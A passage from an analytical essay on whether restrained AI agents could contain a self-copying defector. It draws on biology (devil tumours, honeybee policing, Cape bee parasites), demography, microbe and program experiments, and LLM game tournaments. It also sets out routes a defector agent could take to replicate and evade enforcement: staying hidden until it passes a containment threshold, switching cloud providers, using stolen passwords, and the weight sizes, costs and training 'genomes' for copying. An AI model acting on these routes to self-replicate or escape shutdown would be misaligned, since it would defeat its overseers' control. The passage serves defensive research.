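Early models predicted that a transmissible cancer would drive Tasmanian devils to extinction. But Epstein, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid evolutionary response to a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils*, found that populations were surviving even where the disease had long been present, and that their genes were changing quickly in response. Changes in behaviour help too. Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025) report in *The devil in more detail* that sick devils have less contact with others, and that females use smaller and less overlapping territories after a population has declined. The disease also kills slowly enough for many infected females to breed again first.

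Storfer and colleagues report that the number of new infections each case causes rose to about 3.5 in two tumour lineages and has since fallen to about one, the level at which the number of cases holds steady. Critics showed that this work had overestimated the tumour's mutation rate, but a re-analysis that corrected the error still showed the decline. In a recent simulation, devils survived for another 50 generations in 77% of runs. The cancer survived alongside them in 50% of all runs, and in those the devil population recovered to about 60% of its original size.

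So a majority can still lose much of what it had if it contains a defector late. The devils also had advantages that a population of identical agents might lack. They differed genetically, so the same tumour did not grow equally well in all of them, and the disease was slow enough for selection to make a difference over a few generations. If a fast replicator exploited a flaw shared by every copy of one model, selection would have little variation to act on.

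The known cases probably give too favourable a picture, because a contagious cancer that wiped out its host species would have died out too, perhaps without leaving a trace.

### How honeybees police egg-laying

The queen lays nearly all the eggs in a honeybee colony. Workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker who lays eggs passes on more of her own genes but does less for the colony. If every worker did this, nobody would collect food or look after the young, and the colony would die.

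Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers should lay if nobody stopped them. Let r be the relatedness between workers, which measures how many of their genes they share by descent. If colonies are large and laying workers do no other work, selection favours laying until the proportion of layers reaches

(1 − r) / (1 + r)

A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so the relatedness between workers, r, is only about 0.3, and the formula predicts that 54% of workers should lay eggs. In species whose queen mates once, r is 0.75 and the prediction is 14%. The formula predicts more restraint among closer relatives, but kinship alone cannot explain a colony in which almost no workers lay.

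In honeybee colonies with a queen, only 0.01% to 0.1% of workers lay eggs, and other workers find and eat most of those eggs, a behavior called policing. When a colony loses its queen, policing stops and about 40% of workers lay. Policing may not account for the whole difference, since a queen also produces pheromones that suppress workers' ovaries, as *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* explains.

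Comparing species avoids part of this problem. In 2006, Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared honeybees with nine species of wasp, all in colonies with a queen. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates were more likely to kill those eggs. More workers laid in species where they were more closely related, the opposite of what kinship theory might suggest. But in colonies with no queen, and therefore no policing, closely related workers laid less. Ten species are a small sample, and a correlation can't prove that policing is the cause. The reversal is still good evidence that it is, because relatedness had its expected effect only in colonies without policing.

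Policing can deter worker bees from laying eggs even if they don't foresee punishment. If nestmates destroy nearly all worker-laid eggs, workers who try to lay gain almost nothing and lose time they could spend helping relatives. Over many generations, selection then favours workers who don't try. The owners of AI agents could respond much faster, since they can anticipate that defenders will shut down extra copies. But the threat of shutdown would not deter an agent that copies itself because of a software fault.

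The second-order free-rider problem looks different here, because workers can benefit genetically from policing. When the average relatedness among honeybee workers is 0.3, a worker is related by 0.25 to the queen's sons but by only 0.15 to the average son of another worker. She so passes on more of her genes if she eats other workers' eggs and helps raise her brothers. Across 90 species of ants, bees and wasps, workers' sons made up 0.14% of males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons.

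Relatedness isn't the whole explanation, because workers in some species police even though their queen mates only once. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that policing also prevents the colony from wasting labour, a benefit that biologists have given too little attention. Under either explanation, the benefits of policing can outweigh the effort in ways that might not apply to AI agents.

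Policing works badly when enforcers can't reach the individuals they police. Honeybee workers determine which larvae become queens by controlling their food, and only about one in 10,000 becomes a queen. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, future queens and workers grow up in identical closed cells, where workers can't intervene, and up to 20% of females become queens. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year, so workers kill the rest, which limits the number of queens but wastes a large part of each generation.

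Workers of two Asian honeybee species get around policing by laying eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and no longer police. A replicator might similarly seek out cloud companies that don't check what their customers run.

### The Cape honeybee clone

In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape honeybees from the south of South Africa to the north, where they kept another subspecies, the African honeybee. Cape workers, all descended from a single worker, then began to invade the African colonies as parasites. Neumann and Pirk (2019) report in *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* that the invasion has destroyed thousands of colonies a year and spread over about 275,000 square kilometres, an area larger than the United Kingdom.

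A Cape honeybee worker can found a lineage of egg-layers because she doesn't need a mate to produce daughters. More than 99% of the eggs that Cape workers lay develop into females with a full set of chromosomes, compared with under 1% in other honeybees. The daughters are nearly identical to their mother and can lay the same kind of eggs. When workers of other honeybees lay eggs, nearly all the offspring are sons, which cannot lay eggs themselves.

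Parasitic Cape honeybee workers can drift into other hives, seek them out, or join swarms that later merge with a host colony, according to *Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)* (Neumann and Hepburn, 2002). The guards at the entrance offer little protection because they don't treat Cape workers differently from other bees, as Beekman, Wossler and colleagues report in *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers (Apis mellifera capensis)*.

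Once inside, a parasite gets past two more safeguards. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, found that her ovaries become active even though the colony has a queen, and that the other workers fail to destroy her eggs. The eggs may have a chemical coating similar to that of queen-laid eggs. Parasites also produce queen-like pheromones. The colony loses its queen during the takeover and eventually dies. The African bees policed their own workers effectively, but their policing relied on signals that the clone could imitate. Enforcement against AI agents could fail in the same way if it accepted stolen passwords or forged licences.

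Cape bees may have had little need for egg policing in their own colonies. Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002), in *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, point out that when workers lay female eggs without mating, other workers are as closely related to these eggs as to the queen's, so they gain nothing in relatedness by destroying them. African bees had much more to lose, but their policing had developed against a different kind of egg-laying worker.

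African colonies do have some defences, though. Neumann and Pirk put 50 newly hatched workers of the clone into each of four African colonies of about 3,000 bees, along with 50 ordinary Cape workers and, for comparison, 50 African workers from an unrelated colony. After ten days they took out the survivors, and 36 hours later they repeated the experiment with new bees. The groups disappeared at the following average daily rates.

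| Introduced workers | First round | Second round |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parasitic clone | 19.7% | 39.4% |
| Ordinary Cape bees | 16.8% | 31.4% |
| Unrelated African bees | 13.8% | 21.3% |

A Cape worker needs about six and a half days before she can reproduce. At a constant daily rate of loss, about 24% of the clone's workers would last that long in the first round, but only 4% in the second. The hosts seem to have learned to recognise the intruders, and Neumann and Pirk suggest that the clone's uniformity may have made this easier. Policing also has a drawback, since colonies in the comparison group removed many workers that posed no such threat.

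This was a small experiment in observation hives, and the researchers introduced the invaders, all young bees, at once. In the field, even a 4% chance of success may be enough for a parasite when colonies face repeated intrusions and a single success can destroy a colony. A low average success rate can therefore look reassuring while the lineage continues to spread.

The clone's dependence on its hosts also limits it. Because it kills the colonies it takes over, its descendants must reach new ones before the old ones collapse. For the lineage to keep growing, each lost colony must lead to more than one new takeover on average. If the clone took over every colony within reach, it would die out when they collapsed.

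This limit would be less reliable for AI agents, because a defector might plan ahead. No tumour cell or bee can choose to stay hidden, or to keep its current host healthy, until it has reached enough hosts. An agent that understood how defenders worked could copy itself slowly until it passed the containment threshold, then speed up. A defender that could plan would also have new options, such as searching beyond the places the lineage was known to have reached.

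### Human groups with large families

Some religious communities have far more children than the people around them. This harms nobody and usually breaks no law, so policing plays almost no role. Hardin's argument about people who limit their families can also be made about whole groups, with the conclusion that a group with persistently higher fertility must eventually become the majority.

Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, a Protestant group who live in farming colonies in North America, own property in common and oppose birth control. He cites an average of nine children per Hutterite woman. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* puts the average at about ten for married women born up to the early 1900s, and reports that the group very strictly avoided birth control before the later twentieth century. Hutterite families have since become smaller.

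If every woman had nine children, half of them girls, and all survived to do the same, the population would multiply by 4.5 each generation. With 30-year generations, it would grow by 5% a year and double every 14 years. Early deaths and people who never marry would slow this growth somewhat. *Transmission and prevention of influenza in Hutterites* reports 30,665 Hutterites in Canada. About three-quarters of the colonies are there, which suggests a total of about 40,000 Hutterites. Even if their population doubled only every 20 years, it would reach eight billion in about 350 years.

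This projection's weak point is its assumption that nothing changes for 350 years. Hutterite fertility has already fallen in much less time. Among the Amish, another religious farming community, *Amish fertility in the United States* finds about six children per woman. Fertility among speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the language most Amish use at home, rose in the late 2000s and then fell through 2020–2021.

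Defenders of the argument can reply that the same selection continues inside such groups and favours the members who keep having large families. The Amish study offers some support for this, since fertility rose over the period among people who spoke any Germanic language at home and had no phone. But if less strict families get phones, they leave this category, and the average for the remaining families may rise even though none of them has more children than before.

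Hardin's argument also depends on children taking after their parents in family size, but this link was weak within historical populations. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reviews a study of 10,931 English mothers and daughters between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, in which the correlation between their numbers of children was only 0.02. Among Amish couples who married between 1820 and 1879, the correlation between the number of children they had and the size of their childhood families was 0.09 for wives and 0.07 for husbands.

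By the Price equation, selection raises fertility only slightly when correlations are this low. Suppose women have six children on average, with a standard deviation of three. Mothers with more children have more daughters, so the average daughter comes from a family of 7.5 children. If daughters copied their mothers exactly, they would also average 7.5. With a correlation of 0.02 and the same standard deviation in both generations, they would average 6.03. Even with a correlation of 0.09, the average would rise by only about 0.14 children per generation.

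These correlations don't settle the argument about whole groups, because they measure differences between families in one community, where nearly everyone may follow the same norms. Amish families could vary in size almost at random and still all be much larger than their non-Amish neighbours'.

For a whole group, it matters more whether the children stay. Let a woman in the high-fertility group have f_h daughters on average, and a woman in the majority f_m. A share s of the group's daughters stay, and those who leave have families of the majority's size. If nobody joins from outside, the group multiplies by s × f_h each generation. Its share of the total population falls towards zero if this is less than f_m. Otherwise the share settles at

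(s × f_h − f_m) / (f_h − f_m)

Suppose women in the group have six children and those in the majority have 1.6, so that f_h is 3 and f_m is 0.8.

| Daughters who stay | Group's growth per generation | Group's long-run share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 3-fold | 100% |
| 80% | 2.4-fold | 73% |
| 50% | 1.5-fold | 32% |
| 30% | 0.9-fold | 5% |
| 25% | 0.75-fold | 0% |

If half the daughters leave, the group keeps growing but never becomes a majority, because it also supplies the rest of the population with new members. To become dominant, the group would therefore need to keep both fertility and retention high for centuries. Members can also change their minds about family size and, unlike bees and tumour cells, can plan. But Bostrom describes the Hutterites as seeing many children as a sign of divine blessing, which is different from planning to outnumber their neighbours.

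Software could meet the retention condition much more easily than a religious community can. Suppose a defector's line doubles each generation, the majority holds steady, and one copy in 1,000 returns to restraint. Under the formula, the line's long-run share is 99.8%. To stop that share from growing, defenders would have to convert half of the copies back into self-limiting agents every generation. That is as demanding as shutting half of them down, but each converted copy would join the majority and could help with policing.

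## Controlled experiments with microbes, programs and language models

In a laboratory, researchers can put a greedy type and a restrained type together, change one condition and see whether that changes which type wins. They can't rerun the Cape honeybee invasion with better guards at the hives. They have done such experiments with microbes, small computer programs and language models. "Restraint" meant something different each time, and it rarely meant making fewer copies than an individual could make.

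### Fast microbes and efficient ones

Yeast cells can get energy from glucose by respiration or fermentation. Respiration makes 32 molecules of ATP, which carries energy inside cells, from each molecule of glucose. Fermentation makes only two but uses up glucose much faster, so cells that ferment take food that could have supported many more cells. *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior* therefore calls respiration "cooperative" and fermentation "selfish".

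In 2006, biologists competed two yeast strains that were genetically almost identical but metabolized glucose at different speeds. Depending on how conditions varied in space and time, one strain drove out the other or both survived. *The tragedy of the commons in microbial populations* (2008), a review, explains that both can survive even in a well-mixed population, because fast metabolism has biochemical drawbacks that depend on how crowded the population is. The fast type then loses its advantage as it becomes common. For example, if it grows faster by 0.10 per hour when rare, and this advantage falls by 0.02 for every tenth of the population it gains, it can invade but stops spreading when it makes up half the population.

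Types that consume resources faster aren't always wasteful, either. *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* found that yeast that consumed glucose faster got less growth from it when glucose was scarce, but the pattern disappeared once the comparison included a rich medium. *Niche-driven evolution of metabolic and life-history strategies in natural and domesticated populations* tested a more diverse set of strains and also did not find the pattern in a rich medium.

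The bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* provides a cleaner test. The ordinary strain makes two ATP from each glucose molecule, while a mutant that lacks one enzyme makes three but grows more slowly. In a shared flask, the ordinary strain eats most of the food before the mutant can use it. Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013), in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, removed this advantage by growing each population from a single cell in a tiny water droplet surrounded by oil, where it had the food to itself. Over repeated rounds of growth, this favoured strains that produced more biomass from the same food.

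McCully, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*, repeated the contest between the two strains with a newer kind of droplet. They diluted the bacteria so much that about 80% of the droplets were empty and 98% of the rest contained just one cell. After each round of growth, they broke the droplets, mixed the cells and put them into new droplets. The efficient mutant made up about 80% of the starting mixture. Its share fell below 0.003% within two transfers to fresh food in shared flasks, but rose to 99.33% by the fourth transfer in droplets.

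To see why the droplets reverse the result, suppose each droplet holds enough food for 100 fast cells or 150 efficient ones. If equal numbers of droplets start with each type, the efficient type makes up 60% of the cells after one round. The fast cells finish eating first, but they gain nothing from it because they can't reach the food in other droplets. The ratio of efficient to fast cells grows by half each round, so even an efficient type that starts at 1% becomes the majority after 12 rounds.

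Private food doesn't let a type that is both slower and less efficient take over. McCully and colleagues also mixed the two *Lactococcus* strains with *Escherichia coli* and another bacterium. *E. coli* grew fast and used its food efficiently, and it dominated in both the flasks and the droplets. But the droplets were the only setting where all four strains survived.

Selection in droplets can also favour behaviour that looks wasteful. In *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021) put *E. coli* through 53 rounds in droplets. They expected it to stop turning glucose into acetate, a by-product that still contains usable energy, but it didn't. Unlike *Lactococcus*, *E. coli* can eat its by-product once the glucose is gone, so it wastes little when it has a droplet to itself. The strain they studied in detail had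 evolved smaller cells and grew 39% faster on glucose than its ancestor. Selection had favoured strains that produced more surviving cells, and in this case a faster-growing strain did so.

### Viruses that use up their hosts

A virus that spreads quickly through a group of bacteria can run out of bacteria to infect. In another experiment from 2006, biologists spread *E. coli* and T4, a virus that infects it, across a large network of subpopulations. Some "rapacious" T4 variants displaced "prudent" ones when both competed for the same hosts, but the prudent variants produced more viruses when they were alone. Prudent viruses dominated when migration was restricted to nearby subpopulations, while rapacious viruses evolved when migration was unrestricted.

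*Social Bacteriophages*, a review of how viruses that infect bacteria interact, explains that rapacious viruses win inside a group, but groups that contain them eventually lose to groups of prudent viruses. Suppose rapacious viruses exhaust a group of bacteria in two days and prudent ones take ten. If the rapacious viruses can reach only neighbouring groups, they soon have only exhausted groups around them. If they can travel anywhere, a few that leave within the two days can infect fresh hosts.

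A very small change can turn a prudent virus into a rapacious one. *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens* traced this change to mutations at a single place in the virus's genetic material, so one mutation can produce a defector in a restrained population. Similarly, an owner might be able to turn a self-limiting agent into a defector by changing one line of its instructions.

Local migration doesn't always favour less harmful replicators. Leggett, Wild and colleagues point out in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* that separation selects for parasites that transmit less, and that parasites can do this by exploiting their hosts rapidly. Barriers between cloud companies might likewise slow a defector's spread without making it less destructive inside the companies it reaches.

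### Who pays for the waste

In both the droplet and the virus experiments, the greedy type won when others bore the cost of its waste and lost when its own lineage did. A simple calculation shows how much of the cost it must bear. Let *p* be the share of resources that each individual has to itself, with the rest open to all. Suppose a greedy individual takes *k* times as much from the common part as a restrained one, and a restrained individual makes *e* times as many offspring from each unit it gets. While greedy individuals are rare, each restrained one gets about one unit and each greedy one gets *p* + *k*(1 − *p*). The greedy type can invade if

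p + k(1 − p) > e

When *k* is 3 and *e* is 1.5, greedy individuals can invade if less than 75% of resources are private. Other values give the following thresholds.

| Offspring per unit, restrained relative to greedy | Private share needed if greedy types take 3 times as much | If they take 10 times as much |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 94% |
| 2 | 50% | 89% |
| 3 | 0% | 78% |

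Partial protection can therefore work if the greedy type is wasteful enough. McCully and colleagues also note that partly private food can preserve distinct populations. But if the greedy type wastes nothing, it can invade whenever any resource is shared.

The droplet experiments are better evidence that efficient AI agents can survive than that self-limiting ones can, which is a serious problem for applying the results here. The efficient bacteria are slow, but they are not self-limiting, because they turn all the food they can get into offspring. A self-limiting agent might run one copy on a machine that could run a hundred. Even if every agent had its own securely guarded machines, the defector would make more copies from the same resources, and its share of the population would grow.

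A greedy type can also wipe itself out by destroying the others it depends on. Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in a chemostat, a vessel with a constant flow of fresh medium. The only food was protein, which the bacteria had to digest outside their cells by releasing an enzyme. Bacteria that released the enzyme maintained a dense population on their own. When cheaters that relied on other cells' enzyme were present, the entire population collapsed.

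*Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* had predicted this mathematically. In its model, the ratio of cooperators to cheaters always falls, however few cheaters there are at the start. The cheaters appear to be taking over, but both types die out once too few cooperators remain to make the enzyme. A defector that ran on machines maintained by the majority could also die out if it crowded out the agents doing the maintenance, though the majority would lose first.

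### Programs that copy and steal

Software allows a more direct test, since programs can copy themselves inside a simulated computer. The best-known early example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Its programs competed for space in a shared memory, and parasites that nobody had written appeared and copied themselves by running other programs' copying code. Tierra showed that a population of replicators can produce its own cheats, but its programs had no option to limit their own copying.

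In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) built a world in which programs can also steal. It begins with 16,384 programs, each a random 32-byte string of machine code for the Z80, an old and simple processor. In every round, each program receives 24 units of energy and meets another program. The computer joins the two strings into one shared memory and runs both programs. Each operation uses one unit of energy, and the program with more energy is more likely to act next. Afterwards, the computer splits the memory back into two strings.

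There is no command for copying, so a program reproduces only if its code happens to overwrite its partner with itself. Each new copy replaces another program, so the population never grows. Jha and colleagues could write a working replicator by hand in 11 bytes, and replicators also emerged from the random code.

The researchers added an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner, but some of that energy is lost in the transfer. In the main experiments the loss was a fifth, so a program that steals 16 units gains 12.8. If copying takes 11 operations and a thief steals once, a program's energy changes as follows in a single meeting:

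| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program ends up with more energy if it steals, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they usually predict that thieves will take over when programs meet at random and can't remember past meetings. Yet stealing stayed at low levels, whether programs met at random or met only their neighbours on a grid.

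Jha and colleagues argue that heavy stealing starves the thief. Suppose neither program has saved any energy, so the pair has 48 units between them. A thief has to make 11 writes to copy itself, and if it steals δ units with each write and a fraction α of that reaches it, every write uses up 1 + (1 − α)δ units of the pair's energy. The pair runs out before the copy is complete if

48 < 11 × (1 + (1 − α)δ)

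With α at 0.8, a program can steal up to about 17 units per write and still finish its writes. A program that steals 16 units per write uses 46.2 units and barely finishes. One that steals 32 runs out of units during the seventh write and leaves a useless mixture of two programs. Two programs that don't steal use 22 units to make 11 writes each and have 26 left.

The researchers switched mutation off to check that it wasn't simply breaking the thieves' code. They filled the world with random programs, made 1% of them working replicators and separately placed the STEAL instruction in 1% of the programs. Thieves settled at under 20% of the population, whether programs met at random or only met neighbours. The average number of thefts also dropped sharply when the amount per theft rose from 16, below the calculated limit, to 32, above it.

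Nearly all the programs in this experiment were random code at the start, so restrained replicators and thieves were both rare, and both had plenty of random code to overwrite. A defector among AI agents would instead start among many working agents. The experiment therefore doesn't directly measure whether a rare thief can outgrow an established population that doesn't steal.

Jha and colleagues ran separate simulations of each combination of six theft sizes and four efficiency levels, ten times each. They also shortened STEAL to one byte so that it could evolve more easily and mutations would break it less often. The average shares of thieves were as follows.

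| Energy taken per theft | Thieves' share of the population |
|---:|---:|
| 4 | 11.1% |
| 8 | 16.8% |
| 16 | 31.3% |
| 24 | 7.5% |
| 32 | 22.6% |
| 64 | 30.0% |

Thieves were always a minority on average. Their share dropped steeply as the amount they stole increased from 16 to 24 units, near the limit calculated from the formula, and then rose again with larger thefts. Thieves taking 64 units did about as well as those taking 16.

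The efficiency of stealing made even less difference. Thieves averaged 21.0% of the population when 25% of the stolen energy reached them and 20.4% when 95% did. Starvation can't be the whole explanation, because five of the six sizes of theft would be above the starvation limit at 25% efficiency and none would be at 95%. The formula for the limit assumes a theft with every write, and a thief could avoid the limit by stealing less often or by saving energy first.

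Jha and colleagues think the order of events also matters, and they tested this in a simpler model with 1,000 agents and no mutation. Pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma for energy, and the one with more energy has a better chance of copying itself over the other. If a cooperator and a defector start with 10 units each, the game leaves the cooperator with 8 and the defector with 13.5. The defector has a 63% chance of replacing the cooperator if the copying step comes after the game, but only an even chance if it comes before.

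Defectors took over the whole population when the decision came after the meeting, and cooperators took over when it came before. If agents could also inherit different rules about this order, cooperators took over as long as two defectors gained no energy from meeting each other. Cooperators kept a substantial share of the population even when two defectors did gain energy this way.

AI agents may be closer to the version in which defectors win. A lineage that breaks into a computer can use it straight away to run more copies, so each theft improves its chances in the next contest. To prevent this, defenders would have to freeze stolen accounts or machines before the lineage could use them. An agent that can choose when to copy itself would presumably do so right after a successful theft.

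In a variation that also let programs share energy, the program with more energy always acted first. When each theft took a fixed 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population in one version, even though programs met only their neighbours. When Jha and colleagues gave different parts of the world very different amounts of energy, populations in which programs met at random were stuck with simple programs and little energy, while populations in which programs met only neighbours developed complex replicators that didn't steal. Separation had also helped the prudent viruses.

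The programs had a harder choice when they could earn energy by doing arithmetic. Each earned 120 units if both solved their own problem and 144 if both solved a joint problem. But if one solved its own problem while its partner worked on the joint one, it earned 168 and the partner earned 48. The populations mostly settled on the joint problem. As they learned to do this, stealing increased for a while and then fell.

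The main difficulty in applying these results to self-limiting agents is the meaning of "cooperative". Jha and colleagues stress that their cooperative programs still reproduce by overwriting other programs. They refrain only from destroying energy by theft. Other programs would soon overwrite one that held back from copying.

In one meeting that the researchers recorded step by step, a thief stole twice and ended up with more energy than its partner. But the partner had already overwritten part of the thief's code, which led the thief to an instruction to halt. The partner then defeated the thief by copying its own code over it. A self-limiting agent would do this only if its rules allowed copying for policing. The partner could also write directly into the thief's memory, which most real computers would not let one agent do to another.

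Both kinds of replicator in the experiment copied themselves whenever they could, so the experiment supports only the narrower claim that replicators that avoid ruining their surroundings can beat those that don't. This is close to Hanson's expectation that lineages that copy when it benefits them will outlast those that copy wildly.

### Language models in repeated games

Language models can think, at least to some extent, about what an opponent will do next, while bacteria and Z80 programs cannot. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other gets nothing.

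Each tournament had 24 players. Most included two copies of each of two language models and two copies of each of ten fixed strategies, such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then repeats its opponent's last move. Each player played every other player once, for a total of 276 matches. The researchers then changed the number of copies of each strategy according to its score, and repeated this process over five phases.

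They updated the population by dividing each strategy's average score per move by the average across strategies, squaring the result and multiplying it by the strategy's current number of copies. A strategy with two copies that scored 20% above average would get 2.88, which rounds to three. If it scored less than half the average, it would get less than 0.5, which rounds to zero, so it would die out. They then adjusted the counts to bring the total back to 24.

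The tournaments also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. This matters because a player can punish a defector only if they play another round. Suppose a player faces Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Ignoring the tournaments' 30-round limit, the player can expect the following scores.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
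|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Cooperation scores higher than defection against this opponent only if the chance of the match ending after each round is below 50%. A defector that can keep finding new victims is effectively playing a series of very short matches. Cloud companies could make the matches longer by sharing records of past abuse, so that a lineage expelled by one company would also be expelled by the next. That would work only if they could recognise the lineage under a new name.

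The language models almost always survived. They wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves, often considering how long the match might last and their opponent's strategy. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models cooperated much more, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call catastrophic in hostile conditions. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated OpenAI's model and every other rival but one.

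Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving model and would return to cooperation even after an opponent had exploited it. It still did better than OpenAI's model in the same tournament, so a model could cooperate often without losing. A restrained majority might not have to be ruthless, but it would need to respond when exploited.

These results are suggestive at best. The researchers ran each of the four main combinations of model and match length only once, so luck could have affected which agents survived. They used small models such as GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, which much more capable models have since replaced. They also instructed every model to maximise its score, so the tournaments measured skill at the game more than willingness to hold back.

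The researchers also made the copies, using a formula that rewarded high scores, so no model decided to copy itself. Players could punish only their current opponent, and only by defecting, so nobody could remove a defector or pay others to do it. GovSim, a simulation from 2024, more closely resembled Hardin's pasture because it gave language-model agents a common resource to harvest, and one of its tests added a greedy newcomer. Its agents could limit their harvests, but they could not copy themselves either.

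### Copying, removal and planning

Although microbes, programs and language models have very little in common, greedy types did best across the experiments when they could take from others and move on before the damage affected them. They did worse when they had to live on their own resources or repeatedly met opponents that could retaliate. It is much less clear how they might fare against organised enforcement, because the restrained types had few ways to remove them.

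| Experiment | What the restrained type did | How it could remove a greedy rival |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in droplets | Grew slowly but used food efficiently | It couldn't |
| Viruses in separated groups of bacteria | Used up hosts more slowly | It couldn't |
| Z80 programs | Copied itself without stealing | By copying itself over the rival |
| Language models in tournaments | Cooperated in a game | By retaliating and lowering the rival's score |

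None of these experiments tested a restrained majority that could plan its enforcement against a defector that could plan its escape. In such a contest, how fast the defenders removed copies and how fast the defector made them would both depend on what each side expected the other to do. A defector might spread to several companies before the first one noticed. Defenders might set traps, or leave a known copy running for a while to find the others.

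Researchers could study this with language-model agents on a sealed network, where copying used real computing time and defenders could remove only a limited number of agents. They would have to add a single defector to a working majority of self-limiting agents. They would also have to repeat the test many times, since a lone defector often fails by chance. They could also vary how much warning the defenders got. If a containment threshold exists, defenders who start slightly too late should fail much more often than those who start slightly earlier.

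## What present AI systems can copy and how fast they could multiply

A defector that appeared today would probably be a language model with tools for running code and using the internet. How fast it could multiply would depend on what it copied. It could copy a text file of instructions in a moment, but copying a large model would take hours, and the copy would need a rack of expensive chips to run.

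### Weights, instructions and memory

An agent consists of a model's weights and the files that turn the model into a particular agent, such as its instructions, its notes on past work and the software that lets it act. To copy itself completely, an agent needs access to the weights. People who use Claude or GPT never receive them, because the models run on machines that a company controls. A defector would therefore have to steal the weights or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

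The best open-weight model in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 3 trillion weights, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At half a byte per weight, a common level of compression, the file would be 1.5 terabytes and take more than three hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a working copy would need at least eleven of them, and in practice two servers with eight each. At the same compression, a model with 27 billion weights would fit on a single high-end gaming card and take under two minutes to send.

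An agent can also copy just its instructions and memory and have a company run the model. Each new copy then needs little more than an account and a way to pay. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (word fragments) that Kimi K3.1 Pro reads and $10 per million that it writes (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At those prices, an agent that read five million tokens a day and wrote half a million would cost $15 a day.

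These light copies could multiply very quickly, but the company that runs the model can cut them all off if it recognises them. A lineage could avoid this by switching to another company's model or to weights it had downloaded. It would keep the goals in its instructions, though a different model might follow them differently. Lineages that run their own weights are harder to shut down but need far more hardware.

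### Reproduction by training

A model could also reproduce by training a new one. Hintze compared this method with several ways of passing on weights.

| What the parent passes on | Effort per copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Copying a file | Replicates but can't evolve |
| A program that trains the offspring | Training a small model | Replicates, and selection improves it |
| Weights with random changes | Copying a file | Dies out, stops changing, or adapts a little and stalls |
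| A training program and lessons from the parent | Days of computing | Passes on the program almost exactly but only part of the knowledge |
| Weights and texts for further training | One round of further training | Not tested |

Hintze calls the training program a genome. The simplest one is 1,791 bytes long. When run, the program builds a small language model and trains it on the genome's own text until the model can output that text. The output is the next generation's genome, and any mistakes in it are mutations.

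Hintze followed this genome for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from each. Each time, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and every mistake in the others was fatal. When Hintze added comments, which the computer copies but ignores, a harmless misspelling appeared in one comment. All 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited the misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

Five of nine flagship models wrote a working genome whose offspring could also reproduce. So did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights, but none of the eighteen models that Hintze ran locally in compressed form. The smallest successful model had 27 billion weights. The provider's content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, although that model had written the study's other genomes while working as Hintze's coding assistant.

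Selection could improve these replicators. Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor genome, which copied itself exactly only 5.5% of the time, and gave each member the same amount of computation. Members that copied themselves accurately and with less computation left more working offspring, and after 16 generations the rate of exact copying had risen to 92%.

A replicator that gives up everything else for speed can drive itself extinct. In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents only for how fast they replicated. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

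Another lineage learned a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. It reached a perfect score after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. Traits that did not affect selection decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts that made no difference to its success, and after 300 steps it could answer only 84 of 100 questions about them. A rule against copying would probably disappear faster in such a lineage, because agents that lost the rule would leave more descendants.

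### Numbers without adaptation

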